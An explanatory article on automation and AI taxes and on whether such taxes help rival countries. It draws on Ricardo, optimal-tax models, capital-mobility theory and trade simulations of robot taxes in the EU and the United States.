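# Automation taxes, labor protection and national competitiveness

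## The claim that rivals gain when a country taxes automation

An automation tax is any tax, or withdrawal of a tax break, that makes it more expensive to use machines or software for work that people could do. The idea became widely known in 2017, when Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed that governments tax robots much as they tax the workers robots replace. It has returned with artificial intelligence (AI). In August 2026, Gates called for taxes on robots and on AI tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. A week later, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described a US bill for an excise tax on tokens that would fund housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

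Supporters want the revenue and think current law favors machines. Bill Gates argues that employers pay payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually write off the price of a robot immediately (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective US tax rate at 25.5% on labor and 5% on software and equipment.

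Opponents of automation taxes argue, among other things, that if one country taxes its machines and others do not, the others will produce more cheaply, attract the investment and pull ahead in technology. They say much the same about laws that protect workers from replacement.

### The policies in dispute

A robot tax applies to industrial robots or similar equipment. A token tax applies to the use of AI models, either per token or as a percentage of the sale price. A compute tax applies to chips and computing power. A government can get the same effect without a new tax by reducing a tax break, as South Korea did in 2017 with its tax credits for investment in equipment.

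These are only the best-known designs. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorts the options by who pays and uses "automation taxes" only for four that employers would pay: a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labor and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. He lists token taxes under taxes on AI companies and business users. The tax scholar Bogenschneider, in *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*, lists eleven designs for robots alone, from a tax on the salary a robot would have earned to tradeable permits modeled on carbon markets.

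Employment protection means laws and agreements that make dismissing workers slower or more expensive, for example by requiring notice periods or severance pay. It raises no revenue, but a firm that must pay to dismiss a worker has less reason to buy a machine that would replace that worker.

All of these are distributive regulation, which means rules and taxes intended to change who gains and who loses from a technology. Safety regulation is instead intended to prevent accidents, misuse or loss of control. People who warn about rival countries often use the same words against both, though the argument may not be equally strong in each case.

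### Four steps, each of which can fail

Written out in full, the claim about rivals has four steps:

1. The tax slows the adoption of machines or AI.
2. Slower adoption leaves the country's firms with higher costs than they would otherwise have had.
3. Higher costs lose those firms sales, and investors put the next factory or data center somewhere else.
4. The nation ends up poorer, or behind in technology.

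A tax may be too small to slow automation. A firm that can cut its costs by 40% by automating will still do so if it has to pay a 3% charge. According to Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI destroys its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. An opponent therefore has some trouble arguing that the same token tax will both halt adoption and raise a lot of money.

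If a tax on automation slows adoption, the economy may not lose much. In a 2020 paper summarized by the MIT Stone Center, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argue that the American tax code has led companies to automate even where machines have little or no advantage over people. An economy loses very little by forgoing such machines.

Higher costs, in turn, lead to lost sales only where foreign competitors can take them. Car factories have many such competitors, but hospitals and restaurant chains have few. If the main competitors tax automation too, the cost difference shrinks or disappears.

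The last step depends on what one means by "poorer or behind", and there the word "competitiveness" causes most of the confusion.

Some objections to taxing automation would apply even to a country with no rivals. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury Secretary, said in 2017 that Gates's tax risked being "protectionism against progress", and Robert Seamans of New York University said it would lower growth by discouraging investment in robots. The argument from rivalry is meant for someone who rejects those objections and thinks a tax on machines would help workers at home. It is that the tax would still harm the country because of what other countries will do. David Ricardo made the argument in this form two centuries ago.

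### Ricardo on machinery

Ricardo, the English economist best known for his theory of trade, had long believed that labor-saving machinery benefited every class. He partly retracted this view in 1821, in a chapter called "On Machinery" that he added to the third edition of his main work.

In that chapter of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo gives the example of a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes each year on wages. The workers produce food and necessaries worth £15,000 a year, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half the men to building a machine. By the end of that year the workers have produced a machine worth £7,500 and food worth £7,500, so the capital is intact and the profit is still £2,000. But once the capitalist has spent that profit, only £5,500 remains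 to pay wages the next year, less than half the previous £13,000.

Ricardo concluded that the workers' fear of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error", though he softened the point. He wrote that, in practice, inventions spread gradually and mostly affect where new savings are invested rather than pulling existing capital out of wages. Cheaper goods, he argued, also let capitalists save more and eventually hire more.

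Then, in two closing paragraphs, he argued that a state could never safely discourage machinery anyway, and gave two quite different reasons.

One is about capital. If owners cannot earn the best return at home, they will take their money abroad. A machine at home slows the growth in demand for labor but still needs people to build and run it, whereas capital that has left employs nobody in the country.

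The other argument is about trade, and it would hold even if no capital moved. Suppose a country rejects machines while all others adopt them. Its goods become too expensive to sell abroad, so it pays for imports with money. As money leaves, prices at home fall until its goods are cheap enough to export again. Trade recovers, but on worse terms, because the country now exchanges goods that took two days' labor for goods that took one day abroad. If it had used the machines, its own goods would also have taken one day.

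In Ricardo's account, the loss of foreign sales is temporary, but a day's work permanently buys less. A study that finds no lasting fall in exports after an automation tax therefore does not refute him. Economists now usually discuss this loss using the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports, but that only roughly matches Ricardo's measure, which is days of labor. In his example, the price ratio could stay the same while the workers who make the exports got poorer. It could even improve, since a country that supplies much of the world's output of a good can raise the price by making less of it.

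The argument about capital is the weaker of the two as Ricardo states it. He compares capital that stays and buys machines with capital that leaves, but ignores the possibility that owners keep their capital at home, hire people and accept a lower profit. In his earlier chapter on foreign trade, he had expected most men of property to accept lower profits at home because they were reluctant to entrust their wealth to a foreign government. How much capital moves in response to a tax is an empirical question, and the answer has surely changed since 1821.

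British writers made a similar argument before Ricardo. Tyers and Zhou (2018), in *Automation, taxes and transfers with International rivalry*, draw on the economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues to report that eighteenth-century writers accepted that machinery might "destroy the necessity of labour" but still recommended it because other nations would otherwise out-compete Britain.

### What "competitiveness" can mean

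"Competitiveness" may refer to a country's sales in foreign markets, the location of investment, productivity and real income, or the lead in advanced technology. All four appear in the writings of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that has campaigned against robot taxes for years. In ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots*, a loss of international competitiveness means exports that grow slowly or decline while imports grow. A few pages later, the report discusses competition for internationally mobile investment, and the rest is mostly about productivity. ITIF's later *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) is concerned with American leadership in AI.

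The four often move together, so loose usage does little harm in ordinary conversation. But they can diverge, and export share and real income do so most easily. Suppose a country sells 100 of the 1,000 units that the world exports, and ten years later sells 150 of 2,000. Its share has fallen from 10% to 7.5%, but its people may well be richer than before. A government can also raise export share while lowering real income by holding down wages or the currency, because foreigners then buy more of the country's goods while workers at home can afford less.

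A government can deliberately produce the same effect by withdrawing a tax break. Suppose a machine costs 100, taxpayers cover 10, and the machine saves 95 in wages. The firm buys it because it pays 90 to save 95, but the country as a whole spends 100 to save 95. If the government ends the tax break, the firm goes back to using workers, its costs rise from 90 to 95, and it may lose an order to a foreign competitor whose government still pays the subsidy. Measured by orders, the country may look less competitive, but it has stopped wasting 5 on every machine, provided wages are a fair measure of what the workers could produce elsewhere.

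Measures of investment and technology can mislead in a similar way. A data center with imported chips, foreign owners and a small staff raises investment but adds little to local incomes. A country may also build the world's best AI models while neighbors that only buy them get much of the productivity gain.

Even within one model, whether a policy is a region's best choice can depend on how welfare is measured. Tyers and Zhou simulated six regions of the world economy and found that fostering automation was a region's best choice, whatever the others did, by every measure of welfare they tried except the one that counted only low-skill households.

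### Who makes the case now, and who disputes it

ITIF makes the fullest version of this argument, starting with the need for productivity growth. When it wrote its report on robots, American output per hour had grown only 1.2% a year since 2008, half the rate of the previous thirteen years. It cites Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. It then argues that taxes change how much equipment firms buy, and there is good evidence for this. Eric Zwick and James Mahon found that an American rule letting firms deduct equipment costs early raised investment in eligible equipment, relative to other kinds, by 10.4% in 2001–2004 and 16.9% in 2008–2010.

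ITIF responds to the complaint that the tax code favors machines by arguing that it should. It reads the research as showing that a firm captures only about half of the total benefit of the new equipment it buys, because workers take what they learn to other employers and other firms copy what works. It also argues that payroll tax gives machines little advantage, since employers pass the tax on to workers through lower wages. This is an argument about tax incidence, meaning who ultimately bears a tax regardless of who pays it to the government, and the same reasoning applies to a robot tax. Robot makers might absorb part of the tax by lowering their prices, in which case the firms that use robots would bear less than the full amount.

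ITIF's evidence about other countries is weaker. Its report lists governments that reward investment in machinery, among them Taiwan, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, and credits Taiwan's automation incentive with bringing in more revenue than it cost. The list shows that governments believe they are competing for investment, but not that investment moved. The 2026 article names Brazil and Mexico as new destinations for data centers, but it attributes AI firms' interest in them to American officials' resistance to construction at home, not to an AI tax.

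ITIF also disagrees with Ricardo, who thought that machines often hurt workers but that a country must have them anyway. ITIF sees no good reason to expect lasting harm to workers, so it treats foreign competition as one of several reasons not to tax automation.

Others make the case more briefly. Joachim Englisch, a German tax law scholar quoted by Bogenschneider, expected a robot tax to cause "reduced competitiveness of the respective jurisdiction" and make it less attractive to investors. In The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot*, Robert Atkinson and Kim Se-jin of ITIF reported warnings from Korean business leaders that robot or token taxes would slow investment just when firms need to expand their use of AI. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* predicts that such a tax would harm American "productivity, innovation, and global competitiveness."

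Bogenschneider attacks the claim most directly. He reduces it to two premises, that robots are more efficient than people and that capital always flees taxes, and rejects both. Human labor is sometimes cheaper, he says, and taxes help determine when. He also thinks nearly all the evidence shows capital moving toward high-tax countries, because a deduction for a new machine is worth more where the tax rate is high and multinationals can shift the resulting profits elsewhere.

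This proves less than he thinks, because rich countries have high taxes and a lot of capital for many reasons, and the correlation is weak evidence of what happens when one of them raises a particular tax. His mechanism also works against some of the policies he defends. If generous deductions draw robots to South Korea rather than Panama, as in his example, then a robot tax that takes the form of a smaller deduction reduces that attraction. His argument is a much better defense of a higher corporate tax rate than of a robot tax.

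Some economists accept the claim only for certain taxes. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare a tax on computing power to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They would tax AI services when consumers buy them and exempt business use. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.) Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, defend token taxes by arguing that a charge at the point of sale applies where people use AI, wherever the model runs. That would address the worry about data centers moving abroad, but an exporter would still pay the tax on every token its engineers use. Korinek and Lockwood's exemption for business use is meant to prevent that.

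In the essay that Pringle quotes, Gates argues that with so much innovation on the way, society can put up with "a little inefficiency" from the tax if that keeps people in work. But if the MIT Stone Center is right that the tax code already pushes firms into automation that barely pays, a modest tax on machines could make the economy more efficient, even before considering competition with other countries.

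## Why a country might tax automation: models of a single economy

Economists who study taxation start from a presumption against taxing machines, which would hold even in a country with no rivals. It comes from a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Production is efficient when moving workers, machines and materials among firms cannot produce more of one good without producing less of another. Diamond and Mirrlees showed that a government should keep production efficient even if every tax it can use distorts people's choices. It should therefore not tax intermediate goods, the things firms buy to make other things. These include robots and the AI services that firms buy.

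The argument against a robot tax is roughly that it leads some firms to use people for work that robots would do with fewer resources, so the country produces less. A government might accept that loss to raise money or to move income from one group to another. But it can do both by taxing what people earn and what they buy. Those taxes leave firms free to choose the cheapest method, so the government can achieve the same aims with more to share out. The exemption for business use that Korinek and Lockwood propose for AI taxes follows this logic.

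Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, explain that the theorem holds only if the government has enough separate taxes to influence every relative price in the economy. For example, it would have to tax a machine operator and a designer at different rates even if both earn $50,000. Ordinary income taxes depend on income, not on occupation or hours worked.

That alone does not justify a robot tax. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that production should stay efficient under a single income tax if workers are perfect substitutes, meaning that one skilled worker can always replace, say, two unskilled ones. Relative wages are then fixed, so a tax on machines cannot change them. There is a case for a tax only if workers also do different kinds of work, and machines raise the pay of some while lowering the pay of others. Hisahiro Naito showed this in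 1999, and robots fit the description well.

### Robots and routine workers

Guerreiro and colleagues model an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. As long as firms use both robots and routine workers, the routine wage equals the cost of a robot including tax, because at any higher wage firms would switch to robots. In the simplest version of the model, a 10% robot tax therefore raises the routine wage by 10%. With parameters fitted to American data, the tax also lowers the non-routine wage by a little under 10%.

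A government could instead tax high earners and give the money to low earners, but a generous benefit would encourage non-routine workers to work less. Their hourly pay is higher, so they could earn as much as a routine worker in fewer hours and collect the same benefit. To prevent this, the government has to keep the benefit small. A robot tax narrows the gap in hourly pay, which makes cutting hours to qualify less attractive and lets the government give more to routine workers.

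A robot tax reduces output, but a small one reduces it very little. By the formula in the paper, with hours of work held fixed, a 1% tax lowers the part of net output that depends on non-routine workers by about 0.01%, while a 10% tax lowers it by about 0.9%. Routine workers, however, gain from the first dollar of tax. Some robot tax is therefore worthwhile as long as firms still employ routine workers and the government wants to help them. Once robots do all the routine work, the best tax is zero.

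Bill Gates favored the tax for a different reason, to replace the revenue from lost jobs. In this model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no shortfall to make up.

In the fuller version of the model, people choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later. Older routine workers chose before robots arrived, so the government can help them without drawing anyone else into routine work. Young people have yet to choose, and generous treatment of routine workers would attract more of them to jobs that robots are about to take. The best policy is to tax robots to help older workers while offering the young little redistribution, so that they have a reason to learn other work.

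Guerreiro and colleagues fitted this model to the United States from 1987 to 2017 and computed the best policy for a government starting in 1988. The best robot tax is 7% in the first decade (8.5% in the detailed results), 3% in the second and 1% in the third. It then falls to zero, because by then everyone who chose an occupation before 1988 has retired.

Read literally, that schedule ended in 2018. But the same economists point out that a plan drawn up in 2020 would start with a positive tax again, because the United States never followed the 1988 plan and more of its people went into routine work than the plan would have allowed. Whenever a government reconsiders, there is also a new group of older workers who can no longer change occupations, which gives it the same reason to tax robots. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Because of it, a company deciding where to put a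 factory that will run for thirty years would probably not believe a promise that a robot tax will be temporary.

The robot tax eventually falls to zero in this model because young people can train for work that robots cannot do. When the three economists instead fixed the number of people in each occupation, the best robot tax was higher throughout and approached zero only in the very long run. An earlier model by Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici, in which people cannot choose their skills and technology does not improve, produced a tax on equipment that starts high and keeps rising.

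AI makes this assumption less reliable, since much of the work that young people trained for to avoid competing with robots is office work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) adapt Slavík and Yazici's approach to an economy with manual and cognitive workers and AI. They find that a government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs, which may happen once AI can replace people in enough cognitive tasks. Their result suggests that governments should watch for this point and wait until then to tax AI, even if it is already spreading through offices.

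### How high the tax would be

Other economists have reached a similar conclusion about robots in different ways, and the taxes they find to be best are small. Uwe Thuemmel's model divides workers into three occupations instead of two: routine, non-routine cognitive (such as managers) and non-routine manual (such as cleaners). A robot tax is less well targeted in this model because it supports routine workers' wages but can hurt low-paid manual workers, whose jobs robots do not threaten. Thuemmel (2023) found that the best tax never exceeds about 1%.

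Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023) derived a formula for the best tax that needs only a few measurable quantities, such as how much robots change wages at different levels of pay, instead of a detailed model of the economy. They then filled in published estimates. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* puts the result at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, taking current American income taxes as given. Costinot and Werning applied the same method to imports, which can also widen wage gaps, and got a tax of only 0.03% to 0.11%. They also identified conditions under which the best robot tax falls as automation advances.

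Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, are the most skeptical of a robot tax. Their model of the American economy has skilled workers, unskilled workers and capitalists, who make up 1% of the population and do all the saving. They raise the productivity of robots and AI by 50%, then vary one tax at a time to find the rate that maximizes long-run welfare. The best robot tax is zero. It becomes positive only under more extreme assumptions: 0.2% if productivity rises by 150%, 1% if it rises by 200%, and close to 10% if machines become almost perfect substitutes for unskilled workers.

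These rates are closer than they look, because Guerreiro and colleagues' tax is paid once, when a firm buys a robot, while Nakatani and Miyamoto's is paid every year. With the 15% depreciation and 6% discount rate in their model, 1% a year adds up to about 5% of the purchase price. The two papers nearly agree about the long run, but Nakatani and Miyamoto compare only long-run outcomes, after everyone has adjusted, so they leave out the older workers who are the only reason for the tax in Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

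None of these models is precise enough to set a tax rate. Nakatani and Miyamoto's estimate of the best consumption tax rose from 3.8% in their April draft to 66.8% in their July draft. The best robot tax in their main case was zero in both drafts, which is some reason to trust that result more than the others. Together, the models that tax robots to reduce inequality support a tax of a few percent of the purchase price, perhaps up to 8% for a decade. A tax of that size would do limited good for workers and would probably not ruin an industry.

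### When the tax code already favors machines

Guerreiro and colleagues ask what the best tax system would look like if a government could design it from scratch. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo start from the existing American system, which they argue produces too little employment and too much automation.

Suppose an employer spends 100 a year on a worker, including 25 in taxes, and a machine with almost no tax on it could do the job for 90. The firm buys the machine and saves 10. If the worker then finds no other job, and values her time at the 75 she used to take home, the country has used 90 of resources to free time worth 75, which leaves it 15 poorer. Any tax above 10 on the machine would have prevented the purchase.

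If the worker moves straight to another job where she also produces 100, however, the machine does save the country 10. The bias therefore does most damage where people who lose their jobs stay out of work. ITIF similarly replies that workers bear the payroll tax through lower wages. If they bore all of it, employing them would cost the firm no more than it would without the tax, and the tax would not push the firm toward machines.

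A 2017 law let US firms deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they bought it. The deduction began to shrink in 2023 and had fallen to 40% by the start of 2025, but the One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored it in full that year and made it permanent. A firm that pays the 21% federal corporate tax and buys a machine for 100 now saves 21 in tax at once and later pays 21% of what the machine earns. The government in effect contributes 21% of the cost and takes 21% of the returns, so the firm's rate of return is the same as if there were no corporate tax. If the firm borrows the money and also deducts the interest, its return can be higher than it would be without the tax.

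Firms can deduct wages too, so the corporate tax does not by itself favor machines over workers. Payroll and income taxes do, because they apply to wages and not to machines. Many economists would say that a zero tax on machines is correct and the real problem is the tax on work. Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd are known for the result that a government should not tax capital in the long run, because less saving eventually makes everyone poorer. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's case is therefore strongest if saving does not respond much more strongly to taxes than work does, which economists have debated for decades.

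If the tax code favors machines over workers, a robot tax is only one way to correct it. A cut in payroll taxes would narrow the gap in how the two are taxed without raising any firm's costs, so the argument about international competition would not apply. But the cut would reduce government revenue, and automation may worsen the shortfall.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union, which also tax labor more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but the budget deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of value added (roughly, national output). Tax revenue rises, as Guerreiro and colleagues would expect, but more slowly than the economy, because more of the income goes to lightly taxed capital. Meanwhile, as citizens get richer, they want more health care and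 education. If governments held the quantity of those services constant, the deficit would fall by 1.5 points instead.

So Gates's worry about revenue has some basis, at least where voters expect public services to grow with the economy. But a robot tax is not necessarily the best way to raise the money. Bastani and colleagues leave the choice of tax open, and a higher general tax on capital income or consumption would also raise it.

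### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give an argument for the tax that does not depend on concern about inequality or on any flaw in the tax code. When a firm replaces workers with AI, it keeps all the savings, but those workers then spend less, and most of the spending they cut would have gone to other firms.

In their model, N identical firms sell the same product. Each compares the cost of a worker, w, with the cost of having AI do the same task, and each further task is harder to automate than the last. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the product. A displaced worker replaces a share η of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes λ(1 − η)w of spending from the industry. All N firms share that loss equally, so the firm that caused it bears only 1/N of it. The tax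 that makes the firm pay for the rest is

τ* = λ(1 − η)w × (1 − 1/N).

Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI does the same job for 30. Workers spend half their income in the industry, displaced workers recover 30% of their wages, and there are seven firms. Each automated task then costs the industry 35 in sales, of which the firm that automates loses 5 and its rivals lose 30. A tax of 30, equal to the rivals' loss, raises the cost of the AI to 60. That is still less than 100, so firms would still automate many tasks. With no tax and a very large number of firms, they would automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profits.

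A firm that chose not to automate would lose the savings and still suffer from its rivals' layoffs. An agreement among the firms would fail, because each would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) does not change the incentive to automate, since it raises sales by the same amount whether or not a firm automates. A tax on profits does not change it either, because it takes the same share of profits in both cases. Retraining helps, because workers who find good jobs keep spending. If they all ended up in better-paid jobs, the formula would give a subsidy instead of a tax. A monopolist needs no tax, since it bears the whole loss of sales from its layoffs.

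This tax is much larger than the few percent that the robot models support, so it matters whether the mechanism behind it is real, and there are reasons for doubt. In the basic model, every firm produces the same quantity however much it automates, so the lost spending lowers prices but not output. Buyers benefit from lower prices, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count only profits and workers' money income. They acknowledge that their measure understates the real gains to consumers when AI also raises output. Their conclusion that workers and owners both lose is therefore better supported for money incomes than for living standards.

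The model also leaves out central banks, which could cut interest rates to replace some of the missing spending. In the model, the gap narrows but does not close when owners spend part of their profits in the industry. A distinctive sign of the mechanism would be profits falling while firms lay off large numbers of people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March 2026 that displacement had not yet reached the scale at which this would be visible, and they describe their result as a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

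### National income and the missing rival

A model of a single country can provide evidence about only one of the four meanings of competitiveness, productivity and real income. The best tax in such a model is not necessarily the one that makes the country richest. In Nakatani and Miyamoto's model, the consumption tax of 66.8% cuts output by about 20% but raises welfare by the equivalent of 9% more consumption, because the money goes to people who have little. Lower output therefore does not prove that a robot tax is a mistake, but supporters of a robot tax meant to reduce inequality have to admit that they are choosing to make the country slightly poorer.

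By contrast, a tax that corrects a distortion can raise national income. Whether a robot tax does so over the long run may depend on who saves. In Nakatani and Miyamoto's model, capitalists do all the saving, so a tax on robots cuts investment. Emanuel Gasteiger and Klaus Prettner (2022) assumed instead that people save from their wages when young and live on those savings when old. In their model, automation lowers wages and therefore saving, and the economy stagnates. A robot tax then raises output per person, though it cannot start lasting growth. Real economies have both kinds of saver, but the rich do much of the saving, so Gasteiger and Prettner's result is less likely to apply.

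All these estimates of the best tax come from models in which firms cannot move abroad and customers cannot buy from a foreign competitor, which are the possibilities that most worry opponents of the tax. Guerreiro and colleagues' robot tax raises routine wages because firms can avoid the tax only by hiring workers at home. If a foreign firm sold the same product without paying the tax, some domestic firms would cut production instead of paying higher wages, and the benefit to routine workers would shrink.

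Bastani and colleagues do allow capital to come from abroad. If foreigners finance the new machines, the deficit grows even when governments hold public services constant, because income paid to foreign owners escapes the consumption tax and sometimes the tax on capital. Attracting foreign investment is therefore worth less to a government than the size of the investment suggests.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that a country acting alone could push the use of AI offshore, and they suggest international coordination or border charges like those in climate policy. Their formula also implies, though they do not discuss it, that the right tax on a firm that exports nearly everything is close to zero. Such a firm's own workers buy almost none of what it makes, so its λ is close to zero. Restaurants, shops and other businesses that depend on local spending would pay the most, and these are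 mostly the industries with the fewest foreign rivals.

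## Models with trade and mobile capital

Models of a single economy leave out investors who move their money to avoid a tax and customers who switch to foreign firms. The theory of capital movement is simpler than the theory of trade, and economists developed it in the 1980s for local governments that compete over property taxes.

### Who pays when capital can leave

Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, describe a country of many identical places. Each has a fixed amount of land, and investors move capital among them until it earns the same return everywhere. Firms in each place use capital up to the point where

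r + T = F_K(K).

Here r is the return that investors can get elsewhere, T is the local tax on each unit of capital, and F_K(K) is what the last of K units adds to output. A small place cannot change r, so if it raises T, the last unit has to add more to output. Each extra unit adds less than the previous one, so firms must use less capital.

Suppose a small country has 100 machines, and their owners could earn 10 a year from each one abroad. The first machine adds about 20 a year to output, and each further one adds slightly less, down to 10 for the hundredth. Together they add 1,500. The owners receive 1,000 of this, and the other 500 goes to workers and landowners.

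The government then charges firms 1 a year for each machine. Ten of the machines add less than 11, so firms stop using them and the owners take them abroad. The remaining 90 add 1,395 to output, of which the owners receive 900 and the government 90. That leaves 405 for workers and landowners, 95 less than before the charge, so they would be worse off even if the government gave them all the money it collected. The owners lose nothing, because every machine still earns 10 at home or abroad.

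Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model contains only land and capital, so landowners bear the tax. Later versions replace land with workers who cannot move, so the tax lowers wages.

If every country charges the same tax, owners gain nothing by moving their machines abroad. All 100 machines stay, firms pay no more for them than before, and the owners receive 9 per machine instead of 10. Workers and landowners keep their 500, so the owners bear the whole tax. But each government sets its tax on its own, assuming that the others will not follow, so all of them tax capital too little and provide fewer public services than their residents want. Competition therefore harms public budgets without any capital moving. A country can be right to fear taxing capital alone, even though every country would gain by taxing it together.

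A robot tax would work somewhat differently. The machines in the example make the remaining workers more productive, whereas robots compete with routine workers. If robots leave, routine workers may gain while landowners and non-routine workers lose. An investor can also avoid a robot tax by buying other equipment in the same country. Capital is also less mobile than in the model, especially when the country is large. Capital that leaves the United States pushes down returns elsewhere, so capital owners everywhere bear part of an American tax.

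### From the price of robots to lost exports

Foreign competition adds a second kind of loss, a fall in exports. A rough estimate of that fall is the tax rate multiplied by automation's share of a firm's costs and by the trade elasticity, which is the percentage by which exports fall when a country's costs rise 1% relative to its competitors'.

If robots make up 2% of the cost of each unit and the trade elasticity is 5, a 5% tax on them raises costs by 0.1% and cuts exports by about 0.5%. If automation makes up 30% of the cost, as it might for an exporter that had AI do most of its office work, the same tax raises costs by 1.5% and cuts exports by about 7.5%. The objection that the tax helps foreign rivals therefore grows stronger as automation spreads, even at a constant tax rate.

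These figures assume that firms keep the same production methods and that wages and the exchange rate stay the same. If firms can change their methods, costs rise less, because a firm will switch from robots to people only where that is cheaper than paying the tax, but the saving is slight when the tax is small.

A robot tax affects exporters' costs much more through wages than through robot prices, because exporters employ the routine workers whose pay the tax is meant to raise. If routine workers account for 20% of a firm's costs and the tax raises their pay by 2%, the firm's costs rise by 0.4%, on top of the 0.1% it pays for more expensive robots. The firm may save something on its other workers, whose pay falls in Guerreiro and colleagues' model. Still, a tax that raises routine workers' pay a lot will be expensive for an exporter that employs many of them.

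When a country exports less, foreigners need less of its currency, and the currency loses value until exports recover. This is Ricardo's adjustment, except that the currency falls instead of prices at home. If every exporter's costs rose by 0.1%, a currency fall of roughly 0.1% would make their goods as cheap abroad as before, and households would pay a little more for imports. But if costs rise by 1.5% for car makers and 0.1% for food producers, the currency falls by an amount in between, so food exports grow, car exports shrink, and total exports return to roughly their earlier level. A country that uses the euro has no currency of its own, so it has to adjust through lower wages, which takes longer.

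### A 5% tax across the European Union

*Global Robots* (Leone, 2024) combines trade, wages and the robot industry in one model of 45 countries that produce more than 90% of world output. Firms make goods with robots, routine workers and non-routine workers, and countries trade those goods. Leone used the model to study a 5% tax on robots that firms in the European Union would pay. Governments return the revenue to households. The European Parliament had debated a robot tax in 2017 and voted it down.

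Ten companies, most of them Japanese or European, sell about 90% of the world's robots. Someone has to adapt each robot to its task, and such services account for about two-thirds of the price, so a seller needs branches in every market it serves. If a tax shrinks the European market, some sellers will find their branches there too expensive and leave. Those that stay face less competition and can raise their profit margins.

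Leone ran the model first with the sellers' choices fixed, as most earlier studies had done, and then let them respond. These are the effects on the average EU market:

| | Sellers do not respond | Sellers respond |
|---|---|---|
| Price of robots to users, including tax | +5.2% | +5.5% |
| Robots in use | −4.9% | −5.7% |
| Producers' prices | +1.9% | +1.9% |
| Output | −1.8% | −2.4% |
| Welfare of routine workers | +3.3% | +3.0% |
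| Welfare of non-routine workers | −1.6% | −2.3% |

Leone estimates that the sellers' responses make the effects about 20% larger overall and the fall in output almost a third larger. Users pay more than the full tax here, because robot makers raise their prices instead of cutting them to absorb part of it.

The 1.9% rise in producers' prices is almost twenty times the 0.1% in the earlier example, even though the tax rate is the same. In Leone's model, as in Guerreiro and colleagues', routine wages rise by as much as the price of a robot does, so every firm with routine workers pays more, however few robots it has. This probably overstates the cost of a tax on today's robots, since many routine workers do jobs that no robot on sale can do.

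Outside the EU, firms gain sales but households lose welfare. With sellers' choices held fixed, buyers switch from European goods to others, and output in the average non-EU market rises by 0.8%. Opponents of robot taxes predict this shift. But consumer prices in those countries also rise, by 0.6%, partly because European goods cost more, and household welfare falls by 0.4%. The welfare loss doubles when sellers respond. The EU's rivals therefore become more competitive as measured by foreign sales, but their real income falls, as the EU's does.

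The tax also drives away foreign robot makers more than European ones. The average Asian seller serves 1.6% fewer EU markets, compared with 0.7% fewer for the average European seller, so Leone describes the tax as protectionist in effect. A government in Asia might well retaliate. Leone suggests that if every country adopted the same tax, governments might have no reason to retaliate or to exploit another country's tax. Output would fall in every country, and routine workers would gain while non-routine workers would lose. In a revised version, *Global Robots* (2026), Leone again concludes that sellers' responses enlarge the effects of robot policies and carry them across borders.

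### Large and small buyers of robots

A country that buys many of the world's robots may be able to make foreign robot makers pay part of its robot tax. *Robots and Wage Polarization* (Adachi 2023) studies this possibility for the United States, where about a third of the robots in use are Japanese. The model has three regions (the United States, Japan and the rest of the world) and a trade elasticity of 4.

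Adachi models an unexpected, permanent American tax of 6% on all robot purchases, with no response from other governments. American firms buy fewer robots, so the pre-tax price falls and the country pays less for each robot it imports. This gain in the terms of trade makes Americans slightly richer at first. But firms also replace fewer of the robots that wear out, so the stock shrinks, and within two to three years the lost production outweighs the savings on imports. From then on, real income is lower than it would have been without the tax.

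Adachi also modeled a 33.6% tax on imported robots alone, the rate that raises as much revenue as the broader tax. The price of imported robots drops further and the early gain is larger, but in the long run the United States has 9.7% fewer robots.

The change in national income is small throughout, because robots account for a small share of production costs. The effect on wages takes about ten years, with workers in production and transport gaining and most others losing slightly. If a government adopted the tax to help production and transport workers, the gain in national income would be gone before they had benefited much.

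An American tax on AI would bring less of this early gain. American companies make many of the leading models, so they would bear much of the loss if the tax pushed down the price of tokens. Europe buys much of its AI from the United States, so its position is closer to that of American robot buyers.

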